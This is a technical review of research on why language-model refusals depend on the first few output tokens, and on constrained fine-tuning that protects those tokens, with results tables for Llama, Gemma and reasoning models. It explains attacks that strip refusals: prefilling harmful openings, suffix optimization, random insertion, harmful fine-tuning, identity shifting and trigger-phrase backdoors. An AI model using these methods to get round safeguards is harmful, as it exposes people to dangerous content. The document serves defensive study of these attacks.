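# Do safety constraints on the first tokens protect reasoning models?

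## Why a chat model's refusal depends on its first few tokens

Language models learn to refuse harmful requests during safety training, but later training can undo those refusals. Some defenses keep the first few tokens of a model's output close to those of the original, safety-trained model, because those tokens mostly determine whether a chat model refuses. It is not yet known whether these defenses also protect reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

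### Tokens, training and fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens: short words, pieces of longer words, punctuation marks. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A response of 325 tokens takes 325 such rounds. The procedure has no way to go back and erase a token, so each draw becomes part of what the model reads in every later round. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor per position:

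P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Developers first pretrain a chat model on a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but doesn't consistently refuse harmful requests. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own responses, and training adjusts its weights to favor those that score higher on an estimate of people's preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Safety training is any mix of these methods that teaches a model to refuse, and researchers often call the result an aligned model.

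Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, such as a company's support conversations. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights, adds the product of two thin matrices to each selected weight matrix, and trains only the thin ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

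Harmful fine-tuning is further training that weakens a model's refusals, whether or not the trainer intends it. *Antibody* (2026), a paper on defending fine-tuning services, describes the usual case, in which a customer submits a dataset containing some harmful examples, and the provider trains the model on it and releases the result to the customer. Because the provider fully controls the training, it can choose a training objective that protects refusals. Nobody has that control over open weights, which anyone can download and train.

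According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and its remaining active customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on January 6, 2027. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* fine-tunes open-weight models with LoRA and lets customers write their own loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) and download the trained weights. The company's *Model Lineup* includes reasoning models such as gpt-oss-120b and Kimi-K2-Thinking. A defense built into the loss function protects little when customers write their own, unless the provider adds the defense to the customer's function.

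A chat model's output is its answer, so a refusal such as "I cannot" may begin at the first token. A reasoning model's output has a reasoning trace, marked off by special control tokens, before the final answer, so the same words may first appear at token 1,500. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) describes this layout and judges refusal by the final answer alone, whatever the trace contains. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of the whole output as P(trace | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, trace), so the answer depends on everything in the trace.

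Papers on this subject often report both the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully, and a measure of over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. Both are needed because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

The other is per-token KL divergence, which measures how far two models' next-token distributions differ at one position. If one model gives token v the probability p(v) and the other gives it q(v), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical. For example, suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "I" and "Sure", and a safety-trained model puts 0.95 on "I". Its divergence is about 2.65 against a base model that puts 0.05 on "I", and below 0.02 against one that puts 0.90 on "I". Researchers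 compute the divergence at each position in a text, with both models reading the same preceding tokens, to see where in a response a round of training changed the model.

### The evidence from Llama-2 and Gemma

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) named this dependence on early tokens "shallow safety alignment". They define safety alignment as shallow if it changes the base model's output distribution mainly over the very first few output tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. They compared two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B-IT, with their base models on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 judged whether each output was harmful.

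These models' refusals are nearly formulaic. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to the benchmark, and the Gemma 1.1 chat model opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. When asked how to break into a house, Llama wrote a 325-token refusal, but it was clear from the first two words that it would refuse.

Qi and colleagues then tested the effect of those first words alone. They used base models, which have had no safety training, and started each output with a refusal phrase for the model to continue, a technique called prefilling. The share of harmful outputs fell steeply.

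| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2-7B, harmful outputs | Gemma-7B, harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

For comparison, the safety-trained versions produced harmful outputs in 0% of cases (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) with no prefix. Half a dozen words therefore bring a base model's rate nearly as low as a safety-trained model's. In ordinary text, a passage that begins "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely goes on to give the instructions, and the base model learned that pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore work just by making the opening phrase likely, without changing how the model continues from it.

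To test whether real safety training uses this shortcut, Qi and colleagues paired the 330 instructions with harmful answers generated by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. They then measured the per-token KL divergence between each chat model and its base model along those answers. In both model families, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. So once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model predicts the next token much as the base model would.

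Qi and colleagues make the consequence vivid with an extreme case. Write h for a harmful response, h₁ for its first token and h₂… for the rest. Then

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂… | x, h₁).

Suppose training pushes the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is then 0, so the model looks safe in any test that samples complete responses. But anyone who can supply h₁, or get the model to produce it, is certain to get the rest of the response, because the second factor is still 1.

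In real models, refusal depends largely, but not entirely, on the first few tokens. Prefilling the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer raised the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from near zero to 42.1%. The rate was 51.5% with 10 tokens and 57.0% with 40, so most of the increase came from the first few. Even with 40 tokens, the rate stayed below the 68.6% that the base model reaches with no prefix, which suggests that the chat model retains some resistance that far into a harmful answer. Two other known attacks fit this explanation. One appends an optimized string of characters to the request, usually chosen to make an opening like "Sure, here is" more probable. The other samples many responses at unusual settings until one begins without a refusal, and it succeeded against the same model on 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests.

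Fine-tuning has a similar effect by changing the model's weights. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 pairs of harmful instructions and harmful answers, in batches of 64. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% before training to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, which is fewer than four passes over the 100 examples.

They also analyzed the fine-tuning attack by token position. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the training example's token there. A safety-trained model gives very little probability to the opening of a harmful answer, so the loss at the first few positions starts out high. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of the weight change, is also large at those positions. After a few steps, the fine-tuned model's distribution had moved furthest from the original there. Safety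 training had mostly affected these first tokens, and the attack reversed that effect.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals somewhat. Ordinary fine-tuning on Samsum, a dataset for summarizing dialogues, raised the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 23.4%, and a dataset of database queries raised it to 15.4%. Grade-school math problems had little effect (3.3%). Gemma's rate hardly changed on any of the three datasets, ending between 2.0% and 2.9%, so the effect seems to depend a good deal on the model and the data.

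These position-by-position curves don't prove that the early shift causes the loss of refusals. The shift could be a noticeable side effect of a change throughout the model. A better test is to block the early shift and see whether refusals survive. Qi and colleagues did this with a constrained objective that limits change at the first five positions.

### Why training settles there

Part of the explanation lies in the training data. People writing example refusals for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally write one in which the assistant gives the first step of a bomb recipe and then declines to go on. The model therefore never practices refusing from that point, unless researchers add such examples on purpose, as they do in recovery training. In RLHF, the model learns from its own outputs. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so there are almost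 no harmful continuations for the reward to penalize. Qi and colleagues point out that the training process doesn't account for how many tokens deep the alignment should go.

That account doesn't explain why DPO changes the model so little at the later tokens of a harmful answer. A preference pair for a harmful request often includes a complete harmful answer as the rejected response, so DPO does train on those tokens.

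Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a possible explanation and a proof. They start from a base model's tendency to continue a response in the same vein as its beginning, which they call autoregressive consistency. They then assume a strong version of this tendency. For every response in the safety data, whether a refusal or a harmful answer, and for any small number ε, there is a position t꜀ after which the base model gives each actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. This means the base model can reproduce the rest of the response nearly word for word after t꜀.

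The proof then runs in four steps.

1. A model first computes a raw score for each token and then converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. When one token already holds almost all the probability, small changes in the scores barely alter the result. Lyu and colleagues show that the squared size of the matrix describing this sensitivity is below 2ε at every position after t꜀.
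2. The weights influence the probabilities only through the scores. If the scores' own sensitivity to the weights never exceeds a constant C, then the probabilities' sensitivity to the weights is below C × √(2ε) at late positions.
3. The gradients of the SFT loss and of the DPO loss both break up into one term per token. Step 2 limits each late term, so the early tokens supply most of the gradient.
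4. One small update therefore leaves the late distributions almost where they were, which means that the assumption still holds after it with a slightly larger ε. Repeating the argument covers K updates in a row, and at the end the late distributions are still within a chosen distance of the base model's.

If a model can already complete a refusal when given its opening, there is little to correct in the later tokens, so training mostly changes the first few. Training also has little effect on the later tokens of a harmful answer in a DPO pair, because the base model predicts them with confidence, which makes the gradient that should suppress them small.

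Besides the consistency assumption, the theorem requires training to start from the base model and use plain gradient descent. The sensitivity of the scores, the curvature of the late token probabilities and the size of the loss gradient must all stay below fixed limits. The learning rate must also stay under a ceiling that falls as the number of updates rises, which caps how far the weights can move in total. The theorem therefore doesn't cover long or aggressive training. Lyu and colleagues also assume that training teaches the model to refuse in its early tokens, and their proof covers only the late ones.

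Lyu and colleagues measured how well real models meet the main assumption, using 256 harmful instructions, each with one refusal and one harmful answer. For Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first positions and then leveled off around 0.5. They say the models meet the assumption in a soft sense rather than literally, and point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended prose, where many wordings would work equally well. Their point about prose is fair, but the bound is uninformative at this level, because with ε at 0.5, step 1 only puts the squared sensitivity below 1, which is true of every softmax distribution.

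The weaker claim that real safety training should affect the first tokens more still holds, but the arithmetic doesn't make the late tokens negligible. By a standard identity, the gradient of the loss at one position with respect to the scores has a size between (1 − p) and about 1.4 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct token. A late token with probability 0.5 therefore has a gradient roughly half as large as that of an opening token with probability near zero. The limit in step 3 also grows in proportion to the number of late positions. A refusal has at most a few hundred, but a reasoning trace can have thousands, and many small gradients can add up.

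Lyu and colleagues also gave Llama-2-7B-Chat additional supervised training on ordinary refusals, but prefilling its response with 25 harmful tokens still succeeded 75.3% of the time. More of the usual safety training did not make the alignment deeper, as one would expect from both explanations.

They also tried a random insertion attack, which cuts off a refusal at a random point, inserts the first words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. The attack success rate was above 75% against Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it, and inserting only 10 tokens could turn a refusal into a harmful answer. So a model tends to continue the way its first tokens began, but text inserted later can still change its response. A chat model left to itself seldom produces such text in the middle of a refusal.

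*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a related explanation. It attributes the dependence of safety alignment on token position to gradients that concentrate at early positions and a training signal that weakens along the response. It treats both as results of token-by-token training in general, regardless of the alignment method.

Training that has nothing to do with refusals can also concentrate its effect on the first few tokens. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin its responses with two fixed tokens, a paragraph break followed by "Okay", and left the rest to the model. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 42% to 78%. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. Along the trained model's own solutions,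 the KL divergence between the two models peaked at the first two positions and stayed small afterward. As with the refusal prefixes, the base model could already produce the desired continuation, and much of what training added was a greater chance of starting it.

### How far the measurements carry

Qi and colleagues made their central measurements on older models, Llama-2 from 2023 and first-generation Gemma from 2024. The versions tested have about 7 billion parameters, and both are chat models that begin their answer at the first token. Developers have since changed their safety training, so 68.6% and 87.9% are not estimates for current systems.

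Later work on newer small models suggests that at least the formulaic openings have lasted. *SDialog* (2025), which presents a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, reports that Llama-3 8B Instruct gave "I" a probability of 0.95 as its first token on harmful requests, but spread its probability much more evenly on harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on open-ended questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The large majority of refusals began with "I" for Llama and with "I" or "As" (as in "As a language model") for Qwen, while almost none of the compliant answers did. Llama's compliant answers most often began with "The" or "To".

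These checks show that the first token of a newer chat model is a good sign of what will follow, but they don't show that safety training left later positions unchanged. Testing that requires the KL comparison with the base model, which can reveal changes at later positions too. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method that trains a reasoning model to reason about safety, using rewards that a program can verify. On responses from a safety dataset, the divergence between the model before and after this training stayed high beyond the first few tokens, while on general data it stayed low. Shallow alignment is therefore a common result of common training methods, but training with a different objective can avoid it.

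With reasoning models, the opening word also doesn't indicate whether the model will refuse. Yang and colleagues sampled many responses to harmful requests from the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The vast majority began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", including responses that went on to refuse.

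## How constrained fine-tuning protects the first tokens

Constrained fine-tuning changes the loss function so that training can't easily move the first five tokens of a response away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the safety-trained model. The later tokens train almost as usual. Qi and colleagues designed the method partly to test whether the shift in these early tokens causes fine-tuned models to stop refusing harmful requests. They also recommend it to companies that sell fine-tuning, because a provider can apply it to a customer's whole dataset without finding the harmful examples first.

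### The objective

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimizes the sum of the negative log-probabilities of a response's tokens. Constrained fine-tuning replaces that sum with

L(θ) = − Σₜ (2/βₜ) × log σ( βₜ × log [ P_θ(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / P_ref(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ] )

and minimizes its average over the dataset. The symbols mean the following:

- x is the prompt in the training example, y is the response, and yₜ is the response's token at position t.
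- P_θ is the probability from the model in training, whose weights are θ.
- P_ref is the probability from the reference model, whose weights never change.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- βₜ is a positive constant that the trainer picks in advance for each position. A larger value means a tighter constraint.

Both models read the same prompt and the same earlier tokens of the training response, and the fraction compares how likely each finds the next one. Write Δₜ for the reference model's log-probability of that token minus the fine-tuned model's:

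Δₜ = log P_ref(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log P_θ(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Δₜ is negative when fine-tuning has made the token more likely than it was before. Because −log σ(−z) equals log(1 + e^z), the loss at position t is (2/βₜ) × log(1 + exp(βₜΔₜ)). Deriving its gradient takes four steps.

1. The derivative of log(1 + e^u) with respect to u is σ(u).
2. Here u is βₜΔₜ, so by the chain rule the gradient is (2/βₜ) × σ(βₜΔₜ) × βₜ × ∇Δₜ. The two βₜ factors cancel.
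3. The reference model is frozen, so only the second half of Δₜ depends on θ, and ∇Δₜ = −∇log P_θ(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁).
4. The gradient is therefore −2σ(βₜΔₜ) × ∇log P_θ(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁).

The ordinary gradient is the same expression without the factor 2σ(βₜΔₜ). Constrained fine-tuning is thus ordinary fine-tuning with a weight on each position:

wₜ = 2σ(βₜΔₜ)

At the start of training, the two models are identical, so Δₜ is 0, σ(0) is ½ and the weight is 1 at every position, whatever the value of βₜ. The factor 2/βₜ is in the loss to ensure this. After that, βₜ controls how fast the weight falls as the model departs from the reference.

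### How tightly each setting holds a token

The weight is easier to compute in another form. If r is the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability under the reference model, then wₜ = 2/(1 + r^βₜ). Suppose the reference model gives the opening token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001. As training changes that probability, the weight on the token becomes:

| Current probability | Weight at β = 2 | Weight at β = 0.5 | Weight at β = 0.1 |
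|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.60 | 1.17 | 1.03 |
| 0.001 (unchanged) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.004 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.18 | 0.77 |

When the probability reaches 0.1, the example has almost no influence on this token at β = 2 but still has about three quarters of its normal influence at β = 0.1.

Qi and colleagues prove that as β approaches zero, the loss becomes the ordinary loss plus a constant. They also prove that as β grows very large, the loss approaches 2 × max(Δₜ, 0), which is positive only while the model gives the training token less probability than the reference model does. Raising the token's probability above its original level then doesn't reduce the loss any further.

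Their settings are β = 0.5 at position 1, β = 2 at positions 2 to 5, and β = 0.1 at every later position. At positions 2 to 5, the weight drops below 0.1 once a token has become about 4.4 times as likely as it was before fine-tuning. At position 1 this takes a 361-fold rise, so the first token is constrained much less than the next four. After position 5 it would take a rise of about six trillion times, so the later tokens are practically unconstrained.

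The same settings can be read as limits on how far training can lower the loss. Raising a token's probability from 0.001 to nearly 1 lowers the ordinary loss by 6.9, but it lowers the constrained loss by 5.7 at β = 0.1, 2.6 at β = 0.5 and 0.7 at β = 2.

Because the constraint depends on a ratio, it barely affects tokens to which the reference model already assigned a high probability. A token's probability can at most double if it starts at 0.5, so even at β = 2 the token's weight never falls below 0.4. This helps with harmless data, where the model might have produced many of the opening tokens anyway.

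The extra computation is small because the reference model's probabilities never change, so a provider can compute them once, before training. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, did this for a related method that needs two reference models. Processing about 8,000 math problems with a 7-billion-parameter model took 52 seconds on four H200 processors.

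### What the formula leaves open

The weight wₜ is always between 0 and 2, so each training example keeps pushing up the probability of its own tokens. The push weakens as the probability rises, but nothing in the loss pushes the probability back down. A penalty on the full KL divergence would pull the model back toward the reference model whenever their distributions differ.

Qi and colleagues prove that, for very large β, the loss reaches its minimum only when the two models' distributions are identical. A loss of zero means that the fine-tuned model gives every token at least as much probability as the reference model does, and since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, they must be equal. But the proof requires every token in the vocabulary to have some chance of being the training token in every context. A real dataset usually has one response per prompt, so the loss depends on the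 probability of only one token in each context. It reaches its minimum when that token is at least as probable as it was under the reference model, however much the other tokens' probabilities have changed.

Their derivation also shows how the objective loses its explicit penalty for moving away from the reference model. They start from a reinforcement learning problem that rewards good tokens and subtracts βₜ times the KL divergence from the reference model at each position. The best solution has a known form, which lets them express a token's value through the ratio of the two models' probabilities. They then assume that each training token is probably better than what the reference model would have written, and model that probability with a sigmoid. The resulting expression contains the ratio and a KL term that can't be negative. They drop the KL term and train on the lower bound that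 remains.

At the start of training, every weight equals 1, so the first update is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. A large first update can make a harmful opening much more likely, well past the point where the constraint would have slowed the increase, and nothing afterward reverses the change. Qi and colleagues therefore use a warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually over the first 10 steps.

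Training on the later tokens can also change the first five. In a 300-token training answer, 295 positions have β = 0.1, and a token there whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9 still has a weight of 0.89. The gradients from those positions change the same parameters that produce the first five tokens. The objective limits how much the first five tokens of the training examples contribute to each update, but not how far the first five tokens of the model's own responses can move.

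Training on harmful answers still teaches the model how to continue them. A model trained this way would probably remain vulnerable to prefilling, since an attacker who supplies the opening skips the only part the objective protects. This is an inference from the formula, because Qi and colleagues did not test their constrained models with prefilling.

### Results on two chat models

Qi and colleagues tested the objective on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT with three harmful fine-tuning datasets. The first contains the 100 harmful questions and answers described earlier. The second, called identity shifting, has 100 examples that teach the model to describe itself as absolutely obedient and to open every answer with an affirmative phrase. The third, meant to plant a backdoor, has 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 harmful requests that contain a trigger phrase and receive harmful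 answers. A model trained on it should look safe until someone uses the trigger. They trained the models for 25 passes over the first two datasets.

GPT-4 scored each output's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate counts only outputs that scored 5, so it excludes milder harmful answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
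| Harmful examples | Llama | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Harmful examples | Gemma | 1.8% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Identity shifting | Llama | 0% | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Identity shifting | Gemma | 0% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | Llama | 1.7% | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | Gemma | 1.8% | 82.3% | 1.9% |

The drop on harmful examples is strong evidence that the early shift matters. The constrained model was trained on the same 100 harmful answers 25 times, with nearly full weight on every token after the fifth, and still refused almost all of the test requests.

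Identity shifting leaves a higher attack success rate than harmful examples in both models, probably because its examples share an affirmative opening, so every update pushes the constrained positions in the same direction.

The constraint should also let the model learn harmless tasks. Qi and colleagues trained both models on the dialogue summaries, database queries and grade-school math problems from their earlier comparison. They scored the summaries and queries with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and the math problems (GSM8K) by accuracy.

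| Task | Llama: before | Llama: ordinary | Llama: constrained | Gemma: before | Gemma: ordinary | Gemma: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries (Samsum) | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 | 36.0 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| Database queries | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 88.0 | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| Math problems (GSM8K) | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 | 28.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 |

Gemma performs almost as well with constrained fine-tuning as with ordinary fine-tuning. So does Llama on summaries and queries, but on math it reaches 37.4% instead of 41.7%, losing about a quarter of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning.

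### What the warm-up contributes

Constrained fine-tuning also preserved Llama's refusals better when the training data was harmless. After Llama was trained this way on either dialogue summaries or database queries, the attack success rate was only 3.2%.

Constraining the first tokens can protect refusals even when the fine-tuning dataset contains only harmless examples, and Qi and colleagues suggest that the opening tokens explain why. A chat model assigns a high probability to starting an ordinary answer with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the training examples often start directly with the summary or the query. This mismatch produces large gradients at the first few positions, and the resulting changes may also affect how the model opens its refusals. Consistent with this, most of the damage came early in training. On dialogue summaries, the attack success rate reached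 22.1% after the first 10 steps and 25.5% after more than 600.

If large early steps cause the damage, a warm-up alone should prevent much of it. The main comparison can't test this, because the constrained runs had a warm-up and the ordinary runs didn't. An appendix separates the effects of the warm-up and the constraint for Llama.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Ordinary with warm-up | Constrained without warm-up | Constrained with warm-up |
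|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

When a model is fine-tuned on dialogue summaries, adding only the warm-up works about as well as the full recipe, while adding only the constraint doesn't help. When the model is fine-tuned on harmful examples, the warm-up alone doesn't help, but the constraint alone prevents about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

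Defending against identity shifting requires both the constraint and a warm-up. Without a warm-up, the constrained model complies with 69.6% of the harmful requests, which is worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a warm-up. This would follow from the formula if the first few updates, when the weights are still near 1, teach the model the affirmative opening before the constraint takes hold.

### What the emphasis on five positions contributes

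Qi and colleagues also replaced their position-dependent settings with a single value of β for the whole response. The results for Llama are:

| Measure | 0.5, then 2, then 0.1 | 0.1 everywhere | 0.5 everywhere | 2 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, harmful examples | 4.6% | 86.2% | 7.2% | 0.5% |
| Attack success, identity shifting | 8.1% | 41.6% | 17.1% | 3.4% |
| Attack success, backdoor with trigger | 10.9% | 74.4% | 24.3% | 1.4% |
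| Dialogue summaries, ROUGE-1 | 50.1 | 51.7 | 49.8 | 42.5 |
| Database queries, ROUGE-1 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 92.6 |
| Math problems, accuracy | 37.4% | 39.4% | 34.8% | 2.1% |

The settings for the first two columns of results differ at only five token positions, yet the attack success rate on harmful examples rises from 4.6% to 86.2%. This comparison isolates the role of the early tokens more cleanly than any other in the paper.

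Applying β = 2 at every position gives the best protection, but the model's accuracy on math problems falls to 2.1%, below the 25.5% it had before fine-tuning. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off with a plain KL penalty in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*. The penalty either failed to preserve refusals or kept the model from learning its task, so they constrained chosen words instead of positions.

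The intermediate value, β = 0.5 at every position, is the most interesting for longer outputs. With it, Llama's attack success rate on harmful examples is 7.2%, close to the 4.6% of the original settings, and its math accuracy is 2.6 points lower. A moderate constraint on the whole response is therefore a serious alternative, at least for chat models with short answers. Qi and colleagues didn't test the reverse of their own settings, with a loose constraint through position 5 and a tight one after it. That test would show how much protection comes from constraining only the later positions, which matters a lot if the tokens there determine whether a model complies.

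### Later tests by other groups

Three other groups have used constrained fine-tuning as a baseline for their own methods. They had less reason than its inventors to find good settings for it, so careful tuning would probably achieve better results than they report. Their results do show how the method performs when someone applies it as published.

An and colleagues kept the original β values and trained three chat models on the same 100 harmful examples. In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) did the same with two models, one of them much smaller. They report the share of responses to HEx-PHI that GPT-4o judged safe; in the table below, the rest are counted as harmful.

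| Test | Model | Ordinary: harmful | Constrained: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| An and colleagues, with warm-up | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 87.3% | 6.1% |
| An and colleagues, without warm-up | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 87.8% | 25.2% |
| Peng and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 87.3% | 13.3% |
| An and colleagues, with warm-up | Gemma-3-4B-IT | 91.5% | 10.1% |
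| An and colleagues, without warm-up | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.1% | 21.5% |
| Peng and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 95.2% | 64.2% |

The original result holds up well on Llama-2-7B-Chat, including the dependence on the warm-up. (An and colleagues write that the warm-up makes the baselines less safe, but in their results it makes them safer.) The method also works with LoRA. In An and colleagues' test on the same model, the attack success rate was 76.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.6% after constrained fine-tuning, and the constrained model scored only 1.2 points lower on database queries.

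Protection is weaker for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The model gave harmful responses to 24.5% of the requests before any fine-tuning, so the 64.2% in the table shows a large loss of safety. Peng and colleagues suspect that the β values need tuning for each model, and they point out that the original paper gives no guidance on how to do it.

The training data also matter. An and colleagues trained on the harmful part of BeaverTails, a much larger dataset, and tested with its own set of 700 harmful prompts. Attack success rates across the three models were between 37.8% and 47.7% after constrained fine-tuning, compared with 62.5% to 64.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. More data means more updates. The weight on an opening token shrinks but never reaches zero, so a longer run gives the small updates from opening tokens more time to add up. It also gives the later tokens more time to change the model's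 shared weights. The different test prompts may also explain part of the difference from the results on the smaller dataset.

Constrained fine-tuning had its worst result on a mixture of data that a real customer might submit. Peng and colleagues replaced 5% of a math dataset with harmful examples and trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the mixture. The constraint gave no protection, as only 3.0% of the model's responses to harmful requests were safe, slightly fewer than the 5.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also prevented most of the math learning, leaving accuracy at 12.4%, compared with 33.0% after ordinary fine-tuning.

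Safety improved a great deal when Peng and colleagues added safe examples to the 100 harmful ones. With this mix, the same small model responded safely 46.4% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 83.9% of the time after constrained fine-tuning. A provider with trusted safety data can combine it with constrained fine-tuning.

Later tests with harmless data gave results consistent with the warm-up results. In *LookAhead Tuning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on dialogue summaries and found that 69.7% of its responses to harmful requests were safe with the constraint and 69.1% without it. An and colleagues found a similarly small difference on the same model and task without a warm-up, with attack success rates of 20.0% and 22.1%. Math performance was again lower with the constraint. In Liu and colleagues' test, the constrained model solved 35.6% of the problems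 and the ordinary one 42.9%.

All of these tests use chat models, and the harmful training answers begin at the first token, where the constraint is tight. An and colleagues criticize the hand-picked β values for this reason: they work only if the harmful content is where the trainer expects it. Fine-tuning attacks that act after the opening tokens have already defeated first-token defenses in chat models, as Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2026) showed in *No, of Course I Can!*

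## When a reasoning model decides to refuse

A reasoning model could decide to refuse before its reasoning trace begins, during the trace, or only when it starts the final answer. Researchers have looked for this decision point, the position after which refusal or compliance rarely changes, in two main ways. Some regenerate the rest of the output from different positions and check whether the outcome still varies. Others try to predict the outcome from the model's internal state. They have found early, gradual and very late decisions, partly because they tested different requests and measured different things.

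### How much the trace affects the outcome

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) tested four open-weight models to see whether the request alone determines if a model refuses, in which case there would be no decision to find in the trace. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned to reason by imitating about 800,000 samples from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, a process called distillation. Qwen3-8B also learned from a larger model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was trained with reinforcement learning, including deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety policies in its trace.

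The test used 1,946 harmful or borderline requests from five benchmarks. It also included 500 more borderline requests because GPT-OSS-20B refused so much of the original set. Each model wrote five reasoning traces per request and five final answers from each trace. A judge model, which didn't see the traces, scored every answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing help). If the trace influences the answer, the five answers from one trace should have more similar scores than all 25 answers to the request.

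| Model | Average score | Spread over all answers to a request | Spread over answers from one trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the scores, averaged over requests. Holding the trace fixed roughly halves it in the two DeepSeek models and almost eliminates it in GPT-OSS-20B.

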